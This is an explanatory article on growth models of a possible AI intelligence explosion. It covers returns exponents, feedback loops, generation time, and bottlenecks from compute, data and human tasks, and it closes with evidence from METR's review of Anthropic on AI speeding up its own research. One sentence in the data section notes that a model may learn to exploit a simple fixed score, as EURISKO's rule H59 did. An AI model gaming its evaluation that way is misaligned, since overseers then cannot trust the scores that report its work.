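### Where r might come from

Ord shows how r can come from a standard model of research, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

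dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In this model A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The other two symbols describe ways in which research disappoints:

- λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. It is at most 1, and anything lower means that they duplicate effort or get in one another's way. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make only about 1.5 times as much progress.
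- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that a fixed team can achieve to about 76 percent of what it was.

With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth slows. Jones attributed technology's exponential growth to a growing population, which supplied more and more researchers.

AI could supply them too. Recent models make A the efficiency of AI, meaning how much AI work each unit of computing power provides, and then proceed as follows:

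1. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and do it as well as people.
2. The amount of research labor is then L = compute × A. A data center that runs 1,000 AI researchers can run 2,000 once their efficiency has doubled.
3. Putting this into Jones's equation gives dA/dt = δ × compute^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β).
4. If compute stays fixed, δ × compute^λ is just a constant. The two powers of A combine, which gives r = 1 + λ − β.

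So r is above 1 when λ is greater than β, that is, when the extra AI researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.52, while harder ideas multiply it by 0.76, for a net increase of about 15 percent. If β is 0.8, r is 0.8. The larger workforce still multiplies the growth rate by 1.52, but harder ideas now multiply it by 0.57, for a net decrease of about 13 percent. In the table above, efficiency takes 37.5 years to grow 1,024-fold when r is 1.2 and 150 years when r is 0.8.

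### Adding up the feedback

Better algorithms can also make each AI researcher more capable, as well as allowing a company to run more of them. Cunningham and colleagues model this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 percent change in an input. In their basic model, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is AI capability, and the amounts of human labor and training compute stay fixed. Progress in A keeps accelerating if:

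ε(dA/dt, A) + ε(dA/dt, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Here ε(X, Y) is the percentage change in X when Y rises by 1 percent:

- ε(dA/dt, A) is the direct effect of past discoveries on the pace of new ones, with AI capability held fixed. It is lower when ideas get harder to find.
- ε(C, A) is the effect of more efficient algorithms on AI capability.
- ε(dA/dt, C) is the effect of more capable AI on the pace of discovery.

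The last two multiply because one leads to the other. If 1 percent more efficiency adds 2 percent to capability, and each of those percentage points adds 0.3 percent to the pace of discovery, the loop adds 0.6 percent to that pace. The threshold is 1 because efficiency has risen by 1 percent, and the pace has to rise by more than that for efficiency's percentage growth rate to go up.

The Jones example is a special case. With β = 0.4, the direct effect is 0.6. If capability just means the amount of AI labor, a 1 percent rise in efficiency adds 1 percent to that labor, which raises the pace of discovery by another 0.6 percent. The total is 0.6 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2, as before. If 1 percent more efficiency instead adds only half a percent to useful research ability, because the AI systems are poor at some parts of the work, the total is 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9, and growth slows down. These elasticities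 can also change over time, so a loop may meet the condition for a few years and then stop meeting it.

Better AI can also earn money, which a company can spend on more computing power and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could accelerate progress even without better algorithms. For example, suppose that 1 percent more capability raises revenue by 2 percent, that spending on new chips rises in step with revenue, and that 1 percent more training compute raises capability by 0.6 percent. The product is 1.2, which is above the threshold.

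Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a closely related threshold, which resembles the reproduction number of a disease:

R = χ × a / σ

The potential gain, a, is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. Only a fraction of that gain, χ, gets through testing, training and release to benefit the next system. The symbol σ is how quickly research gets harder. If R is above 1, small improvements grow from one round to the next, and if it is below 1, their effects fade. In the Jones example, if the whole gain gets through, R is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in the accelerating case and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 in the other case.

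In Burtsev's basic model, more money or more researchers can speed up progress without changing R. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence that a loop is sustaining itself, and a loop could cross the threshold before anyone noticed a change in the rate of progress.

Burtsev also finds that a group of companies can cross the threshold when none of them would alone. For example, two laboratories might each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements, which is too low to cross it. If each also gains 0.5 from the other's improvements, through published research or shared tools, their combined R is 1.2.

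### Real loops take time

These growth equations mostly treat improvement as continuous, so that each tiny gain immediately starts to produce the next. But an AI company may spend months training a model, which can't help with research until it is ready. Ord calls the time for one full round of the loop the "generation time" and argues that it has a large effect on what is possible.

If r = 2, c = 1 and A starts at 1, continuous growth takes A to infinity after one year. If A instead grows in year-long rounds, gaining an amount equal to its own square at the end of each, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, reaching 3,263,442 after five years. A is still finite at any later date, because only a finite number of rounds will have finished and each will have added a finite amount.

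Rounds of fixed length keep A from reaching infinity in this example, but it still grows much faster than exponentially. It doubles in the first year, triples in the second and grows sevenfold in the third. Ord thinks a loop with strong enough returns should normally be expected to grow faster than exponentially without ever reaching infinity, although the usual power law rules this out.

To reach infinity by a certain date, a loop has to complete infinitely many rounds before then. Ord proves that this growth happens if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

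- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for puzzles about infinitely many steps.
- A eventually passes every level, given enough rounds.

The first condition requires rounds to shorten fast enough that their total length stays finite. If they last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit. If they last 1 year, then 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, infinitely many rounds take only about 1.64 years.

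The second condition is much easier to meet. Adding 1 to A in every round is enough. So is adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on, because these also add up without limit. Ord compares two loops to show how much more the timing matters. In one, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, so A grows very fast but never becomes infinite. In the other, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year, and adds only 1/n to A, yet A would become infinite after about 101 years.

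### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a loop of this kind in 1985. Suppose AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of computing speed takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes half a year, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years, at which point the speed is infinite.

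But suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the new chips. The first four rounds are the same as before, and every later round takes three months:

| Doublings completed | Computing speed | Date with no floor | Date with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 times | 3 years | 3 years |
| 3 | 8 times | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
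| 4 | 16 times | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.875 years | 4 years |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 3.996 years | 5.25 years |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 3.999996 years | 7.75 years |

With the floor, computing speed is only 32 times its starting value after four years. From then on it grows exponentially, doubling four times a year. The growth rate has stopped rising, but the computers still become 16 times as fast every year, whereas their speed took the first two years to double.

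Ord expects a real intelligence explosion to have a similar shape. Growth would begin at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI shortened each round, and then settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds couldn't get any shorter. That last stage assumes each round improves AI by a constant percentage. If the percentage kept rising, growth could stay faster than exponential even after the rounds reached their minimum length.

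A floor also limits how much a company can gain from doing more research in each round. In Burtsev's model, a small extra improvement can grow by a factor of at most R per round, however much research the company does. If R is 1.5 and a new model takes six months, the improvement can grow by at most 50 percent every six months. To make it grow faster, the company would have to shorten the round or increase R.

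A round takes much longer for some kinds of improvement than for others. An AI can rewrite its harness in seconds, but a better training method may take months to pay off, and a new way of printing circuits on chips may take decades. Ord thinks the fastest loops would soon stop producing gains, because each one changes only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, distinguishes loops in software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delays, and chip production has the longest because it requires new factories. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated Will AI Progress Accelerate* estimates about a 50 percent chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, compared with 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. If these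 rough guesses are right, chip production is the loop most likely to sustain acceleration, even though it is the slowest.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. In the example that went from 1 to 3,263,442 in five years, A doubled once in the first year and nearly 11 times in the fifth. Its average doubling time fell from 12 months to just over one month, while the generation time stayed at one year. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, because measures of capability don't reveal them.

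### What the equations leave out

The biggest gap in the version of Jones's model with AI researchers is that A stands for efficiency, so progress means more researchers of the same ability. Ord points out that this is a model of a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. The model may underestimate what could happen, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

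Yudkowsky had the same reservation about his example of engineers who run on their own chips, because it made minds faster but not smarter. He noted that a chimpanzee can't do in 100 years what a human does in 95. So if an AI lacks an ability that a research problem requires, running a million copies of it may not help.

Making A a measure of intelligence creates a different problem, because intelligence has no agreed scale. In chess, for example, a lead of 400 Elo rating points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every five years, its rating rises in a straight line, so r is 0. But its odds against a fixed opponent grow about tenfold every five years, which is exponential growth, so r is 1. A value of r therefore means little unless the scale is also known.

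Whether a quantity goes to infinity can depend on the scale used to measure it. If a program fails once in 100 tasks, then once in 1,000, and finally never, the average number of tasks between failures goes to infinity, but the success rate rises only from 99 to 100 percent. Ord gives the same warning about a popular measure from the research organization METR, which tracks the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. If that figure became infinite, AI would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR uses, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn quickly.

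The elasticity condition avoids part of this problem because capability is the output of one step in the loop and the input of the next, so its scale cancels out. If researchers switched to a scale on which every percentage change in capability was twice as large, ε(C, A) would double and ε(dA/dt, C) would halve, leaving their product unchanged.

But the condition is about abilities that help AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate these "narrow" capabilities from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. An AI might keep getting better at making training code efficient, where it can check each result quickly, without improving nearly as much at running a business. The research loop could then speed up while most people saw little change.

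Measurement is difficult even on a good scale. If λ is 0.6 and researchers know only that β is between 0.5 and 0.7, then r could be from 0.9 to 1.1. Growth might be slowing down or heading for infinity, and researchers couldn't tell which from the data. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can't settle this without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve, because returns could rise or fall later.

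The value of r describes the shape of the growth curve, not how fast A is rising now. With r = 0.8 and an initial growth rate of 100 percent a year, A would grow 1,024-fold in 15 years. With r = 1.2 and an initial rate of 10 percent, the same growth would take 37.5 years. The loop with r = 0.8 would reach that level more than 20 years sooner, even though its growth rate would be falling. Ord makes a similar point about safety. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never increased, society would still have only one year to adjust to a decade's worth of progress.

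## What can stall the loop

An accelerating loop may not keep accelerating. Most of the growth equations hold the returns exponent fixed. Cunningham and colleagues, however, expect the elasticities behind it to change, because AI will probably help with some parts of AI development much more than others, and the parts that don't improve will then hold back the rest.

### Ceilings

Some code has little room for improvement. If a kernel runs at 50 percent of the speed its chip could reach, even a perfect rewrite would only double its speed. Going from 50 to 75 percent makes it 1.5 times as fast, but going from 90 to 99 percent makes it only 1.1 times as fast. A compiler that optimizes itself is also limited by how fast its code could run on the chip.

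Other algorithms started much further from their limits. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700. This shows that a twofold limit on improvement is not typical, although the measure covers only how well a model predicts text, and past gains don't show how much room is left.

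Burtsev models a loop approaching a ceiling. Capability runs from 0 to a limit of 1, and research gets harder in proportion to 2/(1 − capability). Small improvements grow only while Burtsev's reproduction number, R, is above 1. If the feedback that reaches the next system has a constant strength of 4, R is 2 at the start, 1 when capability is 0.5, and 0.5 when capability is 0.75. The loop therefore stops amplifying improvements halfway to the limit, although capability can still rise after that.

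Burtsev qualifies his own result by arguing that the limit belongs to a particular approach to research, so a new architecture or scientific advance could raise it. If the limit doubled when capability reached half the old limit, R would jump from 1 to 3. Such a limit therefore stops the loop for good only if nobody, human or AI, finds a new approach.

A loop can also make a great deal of progress before it stalls. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden consider a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up progress by improving AI software, without extra chips. They expect it to fizzle out eventually, but they estimate about a 60 percent chance that it would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten.

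### Parts that don't improve

Even if the code that AI works on has no ceiling, the whole system may have one. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

A is overall efficiency, and A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two parts. The cost of each part is 1 divided by its efficiency. If both efficiencies start at 2, each part costs half a unit and A is 1. Now suppose that AI improves only the second part:

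| A2 | Cost of part 1 | Cost of part 2 | Overall efficiency, A | Part 2's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 1.98 | 1% |

However large A2 becomes, A never exceeds 2, because the first part still costs half a unit.

Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". At first, a 1 percent improvement in the second part makes the whole system about 0.5 percent more efficient, which makes the AI more capable and helps it improve the second part again. Once A2 reaches 20, the same 1 percent improvement adds only about 0.09 percent to overall efficiency, and the AI gains much less from it. The loop may therefore meet the elasticity condition for acceleration at first but not later. An observer who saw only the early rounds could easily mistake the spurt for the start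 of an explosion.

The spurt continues if AI begins to improve the first part too. If A1 also rose to 20, A would be 10. A company also has more reason to work on the first part as it comes to dominate the cost. But AI may have neglected that part because progress on it is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where tests are cheap, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where they are expensive, such as designing new architectures. A candidate kernel takes little time to test, whereas a new architecture may need a long training run. Progress could therefore come in several spurts, each ending when it reaches work that is more expensive to test.

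### Narrow skills and broad ones

The loop needs only the narrow capabilities that help AI research, so it could speed up while AI's broad capabilities lagged. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if ordinary growth in model size made AI better than people at improving algorithms, while a shortage of data held it back at other tasks. They find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimization tasks.

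The condition for broad capabilities to accelerate adds one term to the condition for the loop. This term measures how the effect of algorithmic efficiency on broad capabilities changes as efficiency rises. Suppose the loop's elasticities add up to 1.2, so efficiency accelerates, but each 1 percent rise in efficiency makes the next rise 0.3 percent less effective at improving broad capabilities. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. This is below the threshold of 1, so broad capabilities would keep growing, but at a falling percentage rate.

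The boundary between narrow and broad acceleration is blurry, however. Much of mathematics and programming is easy to check, so even a narrow acceleration would affect the economy. Progress in these fields might also spread to others. For example, an AI that became excellent at writing software could build simulations to test work that had been hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of spread is possible, but their model doesn't predict when it would happen or how far it would go.

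### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need to run experiments as well as think of them. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no extra chips, they might spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments. This possible bottleneck is the most disputed objection to a software intelligence explosion.

If computing power isn't a limit, the returns to AI research seem high enough to keep the loop going. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites work by Ho and Whitfill on whether growth in AI labor would outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Labor grows fast enough if their measure is above 1, and their central estimates for three areas of AI research were between 1.2 and 1.9. The evidence on whether computing power would limit the loop is "mixed".

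Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. The elasticity of substitution measures this. Inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of labor and one of computing power, which matter equally, and its research proceeds at a speed of 1. If it adds labor but no chips, a standard formula gives these speeds:

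| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the labor | Speed with 1,000 times the labor | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 (in between) | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 266 | none |

With an elasticity of 0.5, labor runs into the same limit as the improving part in the earlier example, and for the same reason.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude that if labor and computing power are complements, progress can keep accelerating without more chips only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. The in-between case can also stop the acceleration. In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, research depended on labor alone, and the returns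 exponent (the power of A in the growth equation) was 1 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. If labor and computing power each have half the weight, labor contributes 0.3 instead of 0.6, and the exponent falls to 1 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.9. Growth then slows down because the exponent is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how laboratories responded to prices. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, and a laboratory then uses 2 percent more computing power per employee, the elasticity is 2. They had only 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

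Two versions of the model gave opposite answers. In the first, the total amount of computing power matters. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories used so much more of it per employee that the estimate was 2.58. That makes labor and computing power strong substitutes.

The second version uses the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive even as computing power became cheaper. For example, if computing power costs a tenth as much but the largest model needs 100 times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. The estimate in this version was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the laboratory could also run more large experiments.

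Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for research computing, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. The second version therefore assumes a constant number of large experiments, although it is meant to measure the effect of that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the result "badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by You (2025) that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the one-third ratio, unless the two figures define training differently.

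The first version also has problems. If it were correct, taking the size of the largest models into account shouldn't have changed the answer so much. And when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power in another way, the estimate fell to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it would make the inputs weak complements instead of substitutes. Both later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their earlier findings "inconclusive".

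### The reply from Forethought

Forethought had answered an earlier form of the objection a few months before. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argued that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. The research group Epoch objected that computing power would limit this feedback, citing economists' estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing.

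Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that an elasticity of about 0.7 would limit AI software progress to roughly six times today's speed, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. It considers any limit below ten times implausible, because such researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early, run smaller ones and optimize all the software involved. It favors an elasticity of about 0.83 to 1, which puts the limit at 32 times today's speed or higher. These figures are based on judgment and conversations with AI researchers, not on measurements.

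Forethought also doubts that the manufacturing estimates apply. Those estimates come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would increase AI labor many thousands of times. They measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganize around a plentiful input. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganize their research in days or weeks.

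When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't help with experiments at the frontier, because the largest models use the better algorithms too. The most relevant reply to their second version comes from Forethought, which says that researchers may not need such large experiments. It argues that the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's computing power over the previous ten years, so the world could run considerably fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were a bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

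This is a good reason to think that extra researchers may help even without more large experiments. But total computing power grew quickly throughout those ten years, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen with a fixed amount. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, a laboratory can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size test.

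Forethought concludes that a shortage of computing power probably wouldn't stop the loop early on, but could well do so later. It also says the elasticity of 1 it assumed in earlier work was probably a bit too high. It gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI could achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in under a year without more hardware.

### Data and outside information

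A shortage of good data could also hold AI back. Cunningham and colleagues mention one reason for optimism, an argument by Ho and colleagues that most progress in algorithms lets models learn more from the data they have. An AI can also write its own training data, but Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, argues that a model that increasingly learns from itself will get worse. The argument relies on four assumptions:

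1. Each new model learns to imitate its training data.
2. The data are a mixture of fresh material from the world and the previous model's output.
3. The share of fresh material shrinks toward zero.
4. Each training set is finite.

Under these conditions, rare things disappear. Suppose one in every 1,000 sentences a model writes mentions a certain disease, and the next training set contains 1,000 of those sentences. There is about a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case a model that imitated the set perfectly would never mention it. Random errors also build up from one model to the next, with less and less fresh data to correct them. Zenil concludes that such a loop leads to collapse rather than an intelligence explosion.

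The third assumption is essential, because Zenil also proves that an ideal learner eventually matches the real world if the fresh share stays at any fixed level above zero. With 10 percent fresh data, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so about 12 percent of the original error is left after 20 rounds. Even a shrinking share can be enough if it shrinks slowly. If the share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, only 1 percent of the error is left after 99 rounds. If it shrinks faster, to 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its starting level. Real models also add new errors in each round, so they would need more fresh data than an ideal learner.

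The first two assumptions leave out tests. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, and 20 of them give the right answers faster than existing code. If the next model learns only from those 20, it isn't imitating the previous model's usual output. The previous model wrote all the text, but the information about which programs worked came from running them. Zenil accepts that game rules or a compiler can provide this kind of information, citing AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. The revised version of the paper has narrower claims, and its question is whether a proposed design survives "a test whose outcome is not fixed by the model's own current beliefs".

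Much AI research can meet that standard. AlphaEvolve timed its kernels on real chips, and a training run shows whether a new method works, whatever the AI predicted. So Zenil's argument is a good reason not to expect much from a model that only copies itself, but it doesn't rule out a loop that includes such tests. Chen and colleagues found that almost every new system for revising a model's answers relies on an outside signal, such as the result of running code.

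Tests can also stall the loop if they are unreliable or need too much computing power. Zenil warns that a judge trained on the model's own output can deteriorate along with the model, and that a model may learn to exploit a simple fixed score, much as EURISKO's rule H59 did. Better tests often need more computing power, which is also a problem for experiments.

### Choosing what to try

Before a test can compare ideas, someone has to decide which ideas to test and what to measure. Chen and colleagues separate two problems that keep people involved in setting research directions. The first is checking whether a piece of work is good, which better evaluators can help with. The second is "choosing what deserves evaluation at all". For example, an evaluator that perfectly measures the speed of training code can't help a laboratory decide whether it should be working on something else.

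Good judgment matters more when experiments are scarce. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month, and 5 of them lead to improvements. A million AI researchers could propose a million experiments, but the laboratory could still test only 100. It would find about 5 improvements if the researchers chose no better than before, and 20 with the same chips if better judgment raised the success rate to 20 percent. Labor can substitute for computing power in this way, but with experiments of this size, even perfect judgment couldn't produce more than 100 improvements a month.

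Forethought cites a survey that suggests the effect could be large. Eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. That is a small survey of guesses, and the best researchers are probably better at many things besides choosing experiments.

AI may also acquire this judgment. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones. But an idea that looks good can still fail, and Trehan and Chopra later found weaknesses in AI systems' judgment and in their ability to carry out research. Chen and colleagues describe another weakness, "scientific amnesia", in which a system gets better results from one project to the next without accumulating knowledge of how to do research.

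If some tasks in a project still need people, they limit how fast the whole project can go. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and 10 of those hours are work that only people can do. Even if AI did the other 90 hours instantly, the project would go only ten times as fast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* argues that such tasks need not stop the loop if automation advances quickly enough. If better AI cut the human part to 5 hours, the maximum speedup would rise to 20 times, and at 1 hour it would be 100 times.

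*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a growth model. The model leaves out the problem of computing power for experiments. In it, better technology has two effects: it lets each chip do more AI research, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. A company that could run ten times as many copies of the same AI would get only the first effect, so the project would still need its 10 hours of human work, and research could never be more than ten times as fast.

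## Whether AI is now speeding up AI research

AI companies publish several figures for how much AI contributes to their own research. The figures sound alike, but they measure four different things:

- the share of code that AI writes
- individual productivity, or how much more a researcher gets done with AI than without it
- the speed of a company's progress, or how quickly its models improve
- the strength of the feedback, or how much each improvement in the models adds to that speed

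Only the strength of the feedback determines whether the loop can sustain itself, and it is the hardest of the four to measure.

AI can write most of a researcher's code while raising her overall productivity only modestly. Suppose she spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code. AI now writes 80 percent of that code, and requesting and checking it takes her a quarter of the time she would have spent writing it. Her coding now takes 4.8 hours, so she finishes a week's work in 32.8 hours and is about 1.22 times as productive.

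Her company gains less. If labor and computing power matter equally to research, a staff of people like her does research about 1.10 times as fast. If half of the company's progress comes from larger training runs, its models improve only 1.05 times as fast, even though AI writes 80 percent of the code. The feedback could still be zero if the slightly better models are no more useful to researchers than the old ones.

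### What the laboratories report

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its own software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the eightfold increase to estimate individual productivity. With every model he tried, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Under one standard formula, if coding is a third of the job, eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2.

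Kwa's conclusion depends on a line of code being worth as much as it was before 2025 and on programs not having become wordier. If Claude uses three lines where a person used one, the useful increase is only about 2.7-fold, and the same formula gives a factor of 1.4. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

In September Anthropic published an index of who does its AI research. According to the index, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings and might overstate Claude's role. A constant bias would make the 26 percent too high, but it couldn't easily produce such a steep rise. A bigger problem is that the index doesn't measure the value of the work, and Claude could be leading many small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run.

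The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, which predicts that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will perhaps be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter of the work was, but a company would presumably hand over the easiest work first.

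OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), reported that people had still intervened in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it says it is "making strong progress" (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

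### Asking the researchers

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, so asking them is an unreliable way to measure individual productivity, though it is the simplest. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract of a randomized trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Afterward they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20 percent, but the tasks had actually taken them 19 percent longer with AI.

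Those tools are now long out of date, so the trial doesn't show that today's tools slow anyone down. It does show that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI tools speed them up or slow them down. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its heaviest users reported a median productivity gain of 2 times and a mean of over 3. In *wunan's shortform* on the forum LessWrong, wunan shared these figures and a suspicion that they were inflated, and the discussion cited METR's trial as a reason to doubt them.

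Survey answers also depend on whether the question is about speed or about the value of what people produce. METR (2026) asked about the two separately in a survey of AI use at work. Someone who makes a chart in 10 minutes instead of an hour is six times as fast at that task. But if she would never have spent an hour on that chart, AI has saved her no time, and she has only gained a chart that was worth less than an hour of her time. METR still considers surveys useful because they are cheap and can cover questions that are otherwise very hard to study.

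Anthropic used a survey of its staff in the section of its February 2026 risk report on the dangers of automated research. In May, METR (2026) published a review of that section and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections to the survey included its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and METR thought the answers were little evidence about the level of risk either way. It also found that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it.

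Outsiders couldn't check much of the rest. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public, including its own research tests and its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions and received answers, but readers of the risk report could not do the same.

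### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Four METR researchers then worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published their findings on November 5. Anthropic gave them scores for models it hadn't released, data on training methods and computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published report.

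The main evidence that remained was a series of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. As thezvi quotes the result, the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgment, which also drew on the redacted evidence, was similar but less precise. METR thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

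METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this number very uncertain. The 80 percent is a share of the increase in speed, not of Anthropic's total progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and AI's share of that is 0.72. Without AI's help, progress would have been about 1.18 times as fast as before.

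METR reached this attribution largely by ruling out other explanations. Anthropic was using more computing power than before, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR argued that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The acceleration also began at roughly the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

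The timing is weaker support than it appears, because METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since. An experiment would be more convincing. For example, Anthropic could withhold its newest model from randomly chosen teams and compare their progress with that of the others, but this would risk slowing the company in its race with competitors.

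The interviews suggest people still run the research. Staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them and contributes little entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. One researcher said the company had found very promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. Where computing power allows, trying more ideas can make up for weaker judgment in choosing them.

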